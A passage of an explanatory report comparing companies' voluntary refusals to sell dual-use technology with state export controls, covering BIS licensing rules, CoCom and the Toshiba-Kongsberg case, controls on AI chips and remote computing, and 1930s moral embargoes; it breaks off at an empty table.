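# Company restrictions on selling dual-use technology compared with state export controls

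## How does a company's refusal to sell differ from a state's export control?

A dual-use technology is a product, software or know-how with both civilian and military (or repressive) uses. Examples include lasers, encryption software, machine tools and advanced computer chips. The definition Congress adopted in 2018, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), covers items that have civilian applications and also military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction "or law-enforcement-related applications". The law-enforcement wording matters for several cases in this report. A device that sorts internet traffic for a telephone company and can also pick out one person's messages for the police is dual-use, even if no military uses it.

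An export control is a state's legal rule that certain items may not go to certain places, people or uses without a licence, which often carries conditions. A vendor restriction is a company's own rule, not required by law, about whom it sells to or what buyers may do with its products. Both depend on knowing the end user, the person or body that will finally hold the product, and the end use, what they will do with it. A buyer whose order is refused may not be able to tell which kind of rule was applied.

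### Four kinds of vendor restriction

The simplest restriction is to refuse a particular buyer, such as an intelligence service, or a class of buyers, such as prisons. This is easy to apply when the company delivers directly to the buyer, and much harder when it sells through a distributor.

Restrictions by region or ownership exclude everyone in a country, or every firm whose parent company is based there. The ownership test is meant to stop a restricted parent from buying through a subsidiary abroad. A company that adopts this test has to pick a threshold, commonly half the shares, and then trace who owns whom, often through several layers of holding companies.

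A restriction by use lets almost anyone buy the product, but under a contract that forbids certain uses. Technology companies usually put these terms in a usage policy. The weakness is that a buyer can only break the terms after delivery. If the product is an online service, the company can watch for misuse and close the buyer's account, but once it has shipped a physical product, it can do little more than withhold updates, repairs and spare parts.

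The last kind is staged release, in which a company gives selected buyers the product first and may widen access later. This only works while the seller controls every copy, so a developer can't use it for an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. State controls have a similar gap. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, published information and software mostly fall outside the American rules.

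### How a licensing system decides a sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's dual-use export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It is one of three American authorities in the field. The Treasury enforces economic sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and BIS handles commercial goods that could be put to military use (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

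BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

1. Does the rulebook cover the item? It covers everything physically in the United States, everything of US origin wherever in the world it now is, and some foreign-made goods. If the answer is no, the exporter has no duties under the EAR, though a ban on Americans supporting weapons proliferation can still apply.

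2. How does the item classify? The exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. The exporter does this alone or asks BIS for a ruling, but a wrong answer is no excuse for a missing licence. An item under the rulebook that matches no entry gets the residual label EAR99.

3. Where is it going? Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism. The exporter takes those reasons to a chart of countries. An X where the reason meets the destination means that the sale needs a licence. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are not on the chart, because embargo rules of their own apply to them.

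4. Who is the end user? The exporter checks every party to the sale against public lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. A separate list names people who have lost their export privileges altogether.

5. What is the end use? Here the catch-all rules come in. They apply to any item under the rulebook, EAR99 goods included, if it is headed for certain uses: nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, some military and military-intelligence purposes, some supercomputer and chipmaking work.

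6. Does a licence exception apply? Exceptions can lift many of the requirements that come from the list and the chart. They rarely lift the catch-all rules, and no exception lifts a denial order.

7. If a requirement remains, the exporter applies for a licence or drops the sale. Officials can grant the licence with conditions, and can later suspend or revoke it. Breaking a condition is a violation in itself.

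Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026), a one-page copy of the official flow chart, shows where the catch-all rules apply. Items that appear on no list and items whose destination country has no X, the mark for a licence requirement, follow separate branches, but both branches lead to the same check on end users and end uses before the exporter may ship. An ordinary product going to a friendly country can therefore still need a licence.

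Much of that check depends on what the exporter knows. BIS treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and infers that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Under its guidance, a firm may take the customer's word unless it sees a "red flag", such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers. It must then ask questions and, if the answers do not settle the matter, either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. Telling sales staff not to ask about end use makes the firm's position worse.

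### How far the state's rules reach

Technology can be exported without leaving the United States. If an American firm shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in its laboratory in Texas, BIS treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A conversation or a look at a screen counts if it reveals the technology. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, and permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

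The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to some goods that have never been in the United States. A product made abroad comes under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product, and if the destination or customer also meets the conditions of the particular rule. BIS has written several versions, some aimed at countries and others at named firms on the Entity List. A chip factory in Asia that uses American production equipment can therefore need a US licence to sell to a Chinese customer. A foreign product can also come under the EAR because of its US content. For most destinations, this happens when controlled US content exceeds 25 per cent of the product's value. The threshold is 10 per cent for the most restricted countries, and for certain goods any controlled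 US content is enough.

State export controls keep expanding and now reach customers who receive no goods and only rent time on a machine elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

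BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for specified transactions by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The statute allows BIS to notify companies "individually by specific notice". The letter applies even to goods already in transit, which must stop until BIS grants a licence. The letters are not public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies this power as the most probable basis for the June 2026 order restricting two AI models.

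Other letters are softer, and they make it harder to separate a state's control from a company's choice. BIS (2024) says it uses supplier-list letters to name foreign parties that may be passing goods on, red-flag letters to warn a firm about an existing customer, and Project Guardian requests to ask a firm to watch for a particular buyer or inquiry and to deny, or at least suspend, the order. Arnold & Porter's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024) describes all of these as notices asking exporters to stop or check further voluntarily. They impose no licence requirement, but the choice is not entirely free. A firm that ships without resolving a flag BIS has raised risks a violation, and BIS will treat the warning as an aggravating factor. BIS also gives credit to a firm that helps with a Guardian request, even in a later case about something else.

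In a moral embargo, an older practice with even less legal backing, a government publicly asks companies to stop certain sales but doesn't ban them. Any refusal that follows is legally the company's own decision.

The law is clearest on penalties. A wilful violation of the 2018 Act carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to twenty years in prison. Civil fines can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar the offender from exporting. For a trading company, this can be worse than the fine, because other firms may not deal in controlled goods with anyone under such an order.

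### One order, two procedures

In a hypothetical case, an American manufacturer makes an appliance that inspects the contents of network traffic. A reseller abroad orders forty of them, declines the usual installation service, and describes the customer only as a government body in the region.

The state's export rules cover the appliances because they are in the United States. Suppose that no entry on the Commerce Control List describes them, so that they are EAR99. If they did match an entry whose controls apply to the destination, the sale would need a licence or an exception whoever the customer was. The seller must also identify the country of *ultimate* destination, which may not be the country in the reseller's address, and cannot screen a customer without a name. The order also shows at least three of the red flags on the BIS list: reluctance to discuss end use, refusal of routine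 installation, and a distributor who would never be the real user. BIS wrote the last one mainly for chipmaking equipment, but the same reasoning applies here.

So the manufacturer has to ask the reseller. If the reseller will not answer, the manufacturer must give up the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. If it ships anyway and the appliances reach a forbidden user, its failure to go to BIS first is evidence against it.

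Now suppose the reseller does answer, and the answer resolves the red flags. The customer is the interior ministry of a country under no embargo, the ministry is not on any list, and it wants to monitor what citizens do online. The BIS overview of its end-user and end-use rules covers forbidden uses concerning weapons, armed forces, military intelligence, supercomputers and chipmaking, along with listed parties, but not domestic monitoring as such. Unless the country is one of the few with special rules on military end users, which can include police forces, the manufacturer may ship without a licence and need only keep its records for five years.

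Suppose a company receives the same order and its policy has two rules: no sale without a named end user, and no sale for monitoring political opponents. The reseller who won't name the end user fails the first rule, much as before. The reseller who is open about the order passes the first rule but fails the second, whereas nothing in the state's procedure stopped that order. The compliance officer refuses the sale, but the regional sales manager can appeal to the chief executive, who may decide that the ministry's written promise of good behaviour is enough. Nobody outside the company will review that decision. If the refusal stands, the reseller can immediately send the same order to a manufacturer in another country.

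### Legal features side by side

| | State export control | Vendor restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Statute and regulations, which follow the goods after sale | Freedom to choose customers, plus contract terms that bind whoever signed |
| Rival sellers | All sellers within the state's jurisdiction, and some abroad | The company alone |
| Information about buyers | Licence applications, intelligence, trade data, checks abroad | Sales, installation and support records; usage logs for online services |
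| Penalties | Prison, fines, loss of export privileges | Refusal, termination, loss of support, a suit for breach of contract |
| Appeal | Within BIS; very limited review in court | Whatever the company chooses to offer |
| Reversal | A new rule or licence decision, often without public comment | A management decision |

The difference in authority has the largest practical consequences. A contract binds the people who signed it. If a reseller breaks a promise not to supply interior ministries, the manufacturer can sue the reseller, but the ministry promised nothing and can go on using the equipment. American export law, by contrast, continues to apply to the item after it is exported. A later shipment to another country, or a change of end user within the same country, can require its own licence, and whoever makes the transfer is legally responsible.

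A company acting alone can withhold only its own share of the market, and agreeing with competitors on a joint refusal can break competition law. States, however, may cooperate freely. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies tried to cover the market collectively through CoCom, a committee that coordinated controls against communist states. Members of its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, agree on control lists but decide licences nationally. A company's freedom to refuse also has legal limits, as American law forbids firms to join certain boycotts at a foreign government's request.

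The government and the manufacturer each have useful information that the other lacks. BIS can carry out checks abroad before licensing and after shipment, and it can see patterns across thousands of exporters. The manufacturer knows whether the customer's engineers asked odd questions. A good deal of export enforcement consists of getting companies to report what they notice.

U.S. export-control decisions are harder to challenge than most agency decisions. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts them from the usual requirements of public notice and comment and from the usual right to judicial review. An applicant can appeal within BIS, and courts will still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded the statute, but Cremean expects courts to uphold most of what the agency does. A buyer refused by a company has even less recourse, because buyers generally have no right to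 make a company sell to them.

One recent rule suggests that export controls can be as changeable as company policy. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign firm at least half owned by listed organisations. By 10 November it had suspended the rule for a year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, again without public comment. A company can drop its ownership test just as fast. But BIS has to publish a dated change to its general rules, whereas a company can stop enforcing a policy and leave the text on its website.

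### Four outcomes

Whether a company's refusal or a state's export control works depends on which outcome is measured. The cases that follow use the same four outcomes: *compliance* (sellers stopped), *denial* (the buyer went without), *delay or cost* (the buyer got the product later or paid more), and *behaviour change* (the buyer altered its conduct).

Compliance is the easiest outcome to observe, because the evidence is in the seller's own files, such as cancelled orders, refused licences and closed accounts. Governments and companies are also most inclined to report it. But compliance by sellers doesn't show whether the buyer was denied the technology. Suppose that six firms make comparable inspection equipment and five of them refuse to sell to the interior ministry. The ministry needs only one supplier. If the sixth firm has stock, the ministry has lost some choice of supplier and perhaps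 some bargaining power over price, which may be a small loss.

This problem is called foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get a comparable product from sellers outside the restriction. Congress acknowledged in the 2018 Act that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective in preventing end-users from acquiring those items", and the Act requires a process for assessing whether a foreign substitute is good enough and plentiful enough to make a control useless. The problem is greater when a single company restricts sales, because its domestic rivals also remain free to sell.

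Diversion, the movement of a product from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one, can also defeat a restriction that every seller obeys. WilmerHale's *BIS Sets Higher KYC Standards for Companies and Universities* (2024) reports that BIS sent letters about the trade in sensitive parts for Russia, each listing more than 600 suspect foreign parties drawn from commercial trade data. BIS was warning manufacturers that their products could be reaching Russia through third countries, even if they had no Russian customers.

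A buyer may also have stockpiled the product or learned to make it. A claim of denial therefore needs evidence from the buyer's side, such as equipment idle for lack of parts, a programme that stopped, or a substitute that performed worse. Delay and cost can be measured from delivery dates and prices, if anyone recorded them. A change in the buyer's behaviour is the hardest effect to establish, because governments change course for many reasons and seldom credit a supplier. A buyer may also change its behaviour to keep a supplier it could easily replace, and going without the product may not change its behaviour at all.

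## How well have state export controls worked?

CoCom, the Western allies' joint committee, ran the longest peacetime test of export controls. The biggest current test is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. In both cases governments had tools that a company refusing to sell lacks, including criminal penalties and some power over rival sellers. Forbidden goods still got through, and people disagree about how many did and how much it mattered.

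### CoCom's lists, votes and exceptions

The United States had licensed strategic exports since the Export Control Act of 1940, but the Soviet Union could still order the same machines from France or West Germany. By 1948 American officials were asking allies to adopt matching controls. CoCom, the committee that coordinated these controls, opened in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), part of a study for Congress, describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement with no treaty and quite possibly no written text. Members had no legal duty to comply, and they kept the committee's work secret, partly because public debate at home might have forced some to leave.

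The committee kept three lists. The munitions and atomic energy lists caused little argument. The industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers, took up most of the committee's time. Members needed special permission to sell its top grade of goods to the communist bloc. They could sell the middle grade up to a fixed quantity, and the lowest grade if they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, but had fallen to 170 by August 1954 and 149 by 1976.

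CoCom's members all had to agree before it could add an item to its control list, remove one or make an exception. Each government then wrote the list into its own law and enforced it with its own customs officers and police. No member could punish another for selling restricted items without approval. CoCom had a staff of about a dozen and a budget of about $500,000 a year, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Wrubel's (1989) legal study of the worst known breach.

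A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government. If the government backed the sale, it sent the case to the committee in Paris, where the other members had 18 days to answer, with extensions. A single objection was enough to reject it. Members rejected 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. These low rejection rates are weak evidence that the committee approved requests almost automatically, because firms avoid submitting requests they expect to lose and governments often settled awkward cases privately, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. A member could declare a national interest and go ahead despite a rejection, which happened about twelve times in thirty years.

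Export controls could hurt companies that complied with them. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused because the presses could help Soviet aircraft makers, then changed its mind because France could supply similar ones. CoCom still rejected the request, because the French had never asked permission for their own sales and did not admit to them. According to Wrubel, the American company lost the order and the Soviet Union still got its presses.

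### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

American sonar could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. The Soviet Union learned how effective this tracking was from the spy ring of John Walker, a US Navy man who sold it naval secrets, and began looking in the West for tools to make quieter propellers. Smoother, more precisely shaped propellers make less noise, but cutting them requires a computer-controlled milling machine that moves along several axes at once. CoCom prohibited sales of machines with more than two such axes.

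In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba. Toshiba Machine got the controllers, the computers that guide the cutting, from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. The parties signed five contracts in 1981. Two covered the machines and controllers for the Soviet buyer, one had Kongsberg send controllers to Japan for fitting before shipment, and two covered Wako Koeki's finder's fee. Toshiba Machine sold through C. Itoh, its usual export broker, and later admitted that it did so to avoid raising officials' suspicions.

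King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) sets out what changed hands and what the companies told their governments:

| Goods | What they could do | What the papers stated |
|---|---|---|
| Four MBP-110 milling machines (1981, $17.4 million) | Cut propellers up to 30 feet across, moving on nine axes at once | A simpler two-axis model, for an electricity utility in Leningrad |
| Kongsberg controllers and software | Guide the nine-axis machines | Controllers for less advanced machinery; "spare parts" |
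| Four MF-series milling machines (1983, $10.7 million) | Cut large propellers on five axes | Drilling machines |

Neither Japan's nor Norway's licensing system caught the Toshiba Machine fraud by checking the goods. The company's first permit application listed a model that did not appear in its sales brochures, but nobody at the Japanese trade ministry queried it or noticed that the company had shipped something else. Over eighteen months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Western intelligence apparently missed all of this until 1985. According to Japanese officials, the scheme was exposed because Wako Koeki's Moscow manager, Kazuo Kumagai, demanded money for his silence, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials credit a series of clues that they pieced together.

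Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet order in the mid-1970s. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, it then saw a French company, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill the order. When the Soviet buyers returned in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". The company had learned from uneven enforcement in another member state that obeying the controls lost it sales.

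In 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives but gave light penalties, fining the company 2 million yen (about $15,700) and suspending both prison sentences. The charges covered only later supplies of parts and software because a three-year time limit had run out on the machines themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The trade ministry imposed a larger penalty, barring Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which King's College London estimates cost the company over $100 million. Norway shut Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. The chairman and president of Toshiba, the parent company, resigned, though Toshiba denied knowing of the sales.

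Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba imports for up to five years. In a September 1987 text, President Reagan opposed mandatory sanctions and blamed weak national control systems (Reagan Library, 1987). In 1988 Congress settled on lighter sanctions, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and federal purchases from its parent company for three years.

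Compliance improved afterwards, but it took a leak, a scandal and the threat of losing the American market. Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five, extended the time limit and doubled the number of officials checking sensitive exports. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Japanese firms approached deals with the Eastern bloc "with extreme caution".

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

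A Pentagon source told the Christian Science Monitor that the Toshiba sale had gained the Soviet Union seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion over the next fifteen to twenty years to catch up (*Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*). Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that the range at which NATO could hear a Soviet submarine had fallen from 200 miles to 10. King's College London records damage claims from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be much use as an estimate.

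The timing casts doubt on the claim that the machines made Soviet submarines quieter. The Japanese defence critic Hideo Aoki pointed out that the submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, before any machine arrived. The American naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had affected the newest classes, Sierra and Akula. The Soviet navy had launched those submarines by mid-1984, and by Kumagai's account engineers did not finish installing and testing the machines until that autumn. King's College London dates the first two installations to December 1983, but even that leaves little time to design, cut and fit new propellers. Kumagai also said that two of the machines went to a shipyard that built only surface vessels. Polmar attributed the quieter submarines to other changes, such as mounting engines on supports that absorb vibration and reducing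 the noise of coolant pumps.

An American government source told the Los Angeles Times for its 1987 report *Toshiba* that the Soviet submarines went silent only after Toshiba's delivery, although the Soviet Union already had French machines. According to Wrubel, officials later changed their account and came to believe that the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers and the nine-axis machines had been used for aircraft carriers. By 1988 officials had also contradicted one another on whether the submarines became quieter before or after the sale.

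The evidence best supports Polmar's reading, in which the machines were likely to bring cheaper, faster and perhaps better propellers in later years but did not cause the change that had alarmed the US Navy. Whichever reading is right, the control failed to keep the machines from the Soviet Union, and Toshiba Machine was not the only company whose equipment got through. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

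### Telephone switches and fibre-optic cable

CoCom did better at delaying the construction of large systems that needed years of Western help. In the mid-1980s its members added telecommunications switching equipment to the industrial list. A digital telephone switch is a specialised computer that routes calls, and it works equally well in military and civilian telephone networks.

Fibre-optic cable was a concern mostly because it is harder to intercept than microwave and satellite links. An intelligence agency can pick up those links from a distance, but it needs physical access to a cable. In 1990 the US government refused to let the telephone company US West join an international consortium planning a fibre-optic line across the Soviet Union between Europe and Japan. American officials feared that the Soviet military would move its traffic onto the line. The case for building it was partly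 commercial and partly political, since a more open Soviet Union would need modern telephones.

The limits did not last long, for reasons that had little to do with whether they worked. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had ended communist rule, needed working telephone networks and were willing to accept checks on imported equipment. Allied manufacturers wanted the contracts. CoCom cut its industrial list in 1990 and again in 1991, and relaxed controls more for Central Europe than for the Soviet Union. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed a similar approach for dual-use goods in *Elements of a New Response*, a chapter of their 1991 report. They wanted CoCom to approve sales with conditions on end use instead of refusing them, and expected checks to become easier as the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe opened up.

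Russia had digital long-distance links across the country within a few years of the Soviet collapse, so the 1990 refusal only delayed them. Intelligence agencies do not publish how much such a delay helps them, so outsiders cannot say whether it justified the lost contracts.

### Verdicts on CoCom and estimates of its cost

Scholars have generally judged CoCom by what its members agreed to withhold. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguished a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of direct military value, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken the other side's whole economy. Western European governments went along with the embargo for decades but resisted economic warfare. Mastanduno also argued that CoCom's strength depended on American conduct, and that Washington's long delays and frequent requests for exceptions weakened the allies'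 discipline.

A National Academies panel judged CoCom "a reasonably effective, albeit imperfect, instrument of control" in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of its 1987 report, and saw no workable alternative. The weakest point was trade through third countries, because few members checked whether buyers in places such as neutral European states were passing goods east. The panel also thought the list was longer than members could enforce. Removing an item took a unanimous vote, so one government could keep a control that the others no longer believed in, and the others could respond by enforcing it laxly.

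French and West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that firms avoided selling their latest technology to the Soviet Union because they did not want to create a competitor. Some French officials thought this worked better than CoCom. But firms protecting their market share could still sell older technology, and a machine tool that is years behind the market can still be useful to a navy.

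The 1987 panel estimated that controls had cost American firms $9.3 billion in 1985 sales and the economy 188,000 jobs. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who oversaw export controls, denounced the report, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. A 1985 Pentagon study, cited in the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, had estimated that leaked technology cost Western defence budgets $20 to $50 billion a year.

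These figures cannot be compared. The Pentagon's number is what failed controls cost, and it does not measure how much the remaining controls saved. The panel's number counts lost sales, which overstates the economic loss because workers and factories that lose one order usually find others. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*, written around 1999, makes that point and puts the yearly loss at between $500 million and $14 billion.

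The evidence on foreign availability is less ambiguous. In July 1978 President Carter denied the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French company got the contract. Congress addressed this problem by amending the law in 1988. According to *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the National Academies' second report, the amended law let the United States keep national security controls of its own only on items that buyers could not get elsewhere.

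### Controls on AI chips since October 2022

In October 2022 BIS required licences for sales to China of the most capable AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The supply of these chips was far more concentrated than that of milling machines had been. Nvidia, an American company, designed most of them, and nearly all advanced chip factories used American tools, so the foreign direct product rule let BIS apply its controls to chips made in Taiwan and South Korea without other governments' agreement. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on chipmaking machinery in 2023.

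Buyers and sellers adapted to the controls. Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, to fall just under the 2022 limits, and BIS closed that gap a year later. Policy then became less consistent. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing and controlled AI model weights, but BIS never enforced it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. By August it was ready to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent share. The government's willingness to license these sales makes it hard to assess how well the controls deny chips to China.

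Until November 2026, the rules also had a large gap. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a rack of advanced chips could therefore rent access to one in a third country. This was not diversion in the ordinary sense, because the chips never entered China.

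### The remote-access rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in force since 19 November, bases licence requirements for renting "significant" computing power on where the renter or its parent company is headquartered, wherever in the world the data centre is. BIS already applied this test to chip shipments. The rule also treats Macau like the arms-embargoed countries.

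"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

Suppose a data-centre operator in Japan owns 5,000 such chips and rents some to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, its only customer of this kind. If the subsidiary rents 500, it stays under the threshold. If it rents 1,000, the arrangement needs a licence, even though the tenant is a Singapore company and the chips stay in Japan. Renting 500 at each of two sites also needs a licence if the sites are linked so that they share work, because the rule counts linked sites together. If the operator buys its chips for other customers and takes on the Chinese group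 later, it must apply for the licence itself. Operators that were already supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenant is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. It has also limited how chip factories can show that an order from a designer in a restricted country is not for a controlled data-centre chip.

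The rule already has some visible weak points. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows, and ownership can run through many layers. Tenants could also divide their work among unconnected sites, each below the threshold. That would hamper training a large model, which needs thousands of chips in constant communication, but would interfere much less with running a finished model for customers. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, so operators must be able to tell that work from training a general model on the same hardware. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "contestable" claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal.

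### Smuggled chips and the effect on Chinese AI

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate, from a 2025 Center for a New American Security paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there was little direct evidence. Individual cases suggest that the sums are large. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China, though the share that did is disputed.

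Smuggling and renting have different implications for the four outcomes. A smuggled chip means that compliance failed somewhere along the chain of sale, but before November 2026 a Chinese company could get computing power by renting chips even if every seller had complied. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes the rule as an attempt to stop Chinese AI firms from renting chips in other countries' data centres.

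Both sides of the debate over what the controls achieved use the Chinese company DeepSeek as their main example. In December 2024 it released V3, a strong model trained on 2,048 H800 chips. Critics of the controls took this as proof that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to about half while local rivals grew. He had an obvious interest in selling there again, but the lost sales were real, and the National Academies had counted the same cost in 1987.

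Supporters of the controls point out that Nvidia built the H800 to fit under the 2022 limits. They therefore see DeepSeek's model as evidence against the first version of the rule, whose gap BIS closed in October 2023, but as little evidence about later versions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This is unusually good evidence from the buyer's side, and it suggests that the controls caused delay and expense, though they did not stop the company from building a competitive model.

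The controls have not obviously changed the Chinese government's behaviour, apart from prompting more spending on domestic chips and, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported, a threat of countermeasures over the new rule. The new rule could at least improve the evidence. A cluster like the one that trained V3 has a TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold, so a Chinese company that wanted to rent one abroad would now appear in a licence application, unless the operator did not know, or chose not to ask, who the customer was.

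## What happened when arms makers were asked, or chose, to hold back?

In the 1930s the United States twice tried a moral embargo, a public request not backed by a legal ban. Exporters ignored the first, on oil and other war materials for Italy, but almost all obeyed the second, on aircraft for Japan. In 2016 the German gunmaker Heckler & Koch limited whom it would sell to, although German licensing policy had already made many of the excluded sales difficult.

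### The 1935 request over Italy and Ethiopia

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. A new Neutrality Act stopped American firms from selling arms to either side, but it did not cover oil, metals or trucks, so President Roosevelt could only try to persuade the exporters of those goods. On 5 October he said that Americans who traded with either country did so "at their own risk". Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, added five days later that the President had not meant to encourage such trade, but neither man had yet told exporters to hold back.

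The Evening Post's *Warning Ignored* (1935) described Commerce Department reports that exporters were ignoring the warning completely. New Orleans and other ports on the Gulf of Mexico were busier than they had been for years, mostly with petroleum and cotton. Petroleum shipments to Italy in August and September were up 600 per cent on the same months of an earlier year. Because both months came before the warning and the invasion, the increase mainly suggests that Italy was stocking up, and is weaker evidence that exporters were defying the warning.

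In the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (15 November 1935), Hull listed oil, copper, trucks, tractors, scrap iron and scrap steel as essential war materials. He said that considerably more of them were being exported for war purposes and called the trade "directly contrary to the policy of this Government". He threatened no penalty, but the Commerce Department would list all exports to Italy and Ethiopia and compare them with the previous year's. Hull did not say how much exporters could acceptably sell, which became a problem when other countries considered an oil embargo.

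### Could an oil embargo have stopped Italy?

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, imposed sanctions on Italy on 18 November 1935. Its members banned imports from Italy and arms sales and loans to it, but kept selling it oil, coal, iron and steel. In January 1936 they dropped a proposal to add those goods because they expected it not to work. Opposition in the British and French cabinets blocked another attempt in March. Later writers often blamed the failure of the sanctions on the omission of these goods. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini said in 1938 that sanctions on minerals would have forced him to leave Ethiopia "within a week".

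The economic historian Ristuccia, in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, disagrees. A League committee of experts estimated that Italy held at least 700,000 tonnes of oil and oil products in December 1935, and that the war used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. If the army had priority over other users, it could have fought on those stocks for nearly two years. It took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936. Ristuccia thinks only military action, or probably closing the Suez Canal, would have stopped the invasion. An oil embargo could at most have hurt factories in Italy.

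How much a League oil embargo would have hurt Italy depended on American exporters. The League's experts advised that an embargo by members alone would only make oil more expensive and harder to buy, but that it would work if the United States limited its sales to their normal level before 1935. Ristuccia used monthly data from 1930 to 1935 to estimate how much crude oil Italian industry needed, then calculated the shortfall if League members had stopped selling and American firms had sold a "normal" amount.

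| American crude sold to Italy each month | Italian government's response | Industrial output, March to June 1936 |
|---|---|---|
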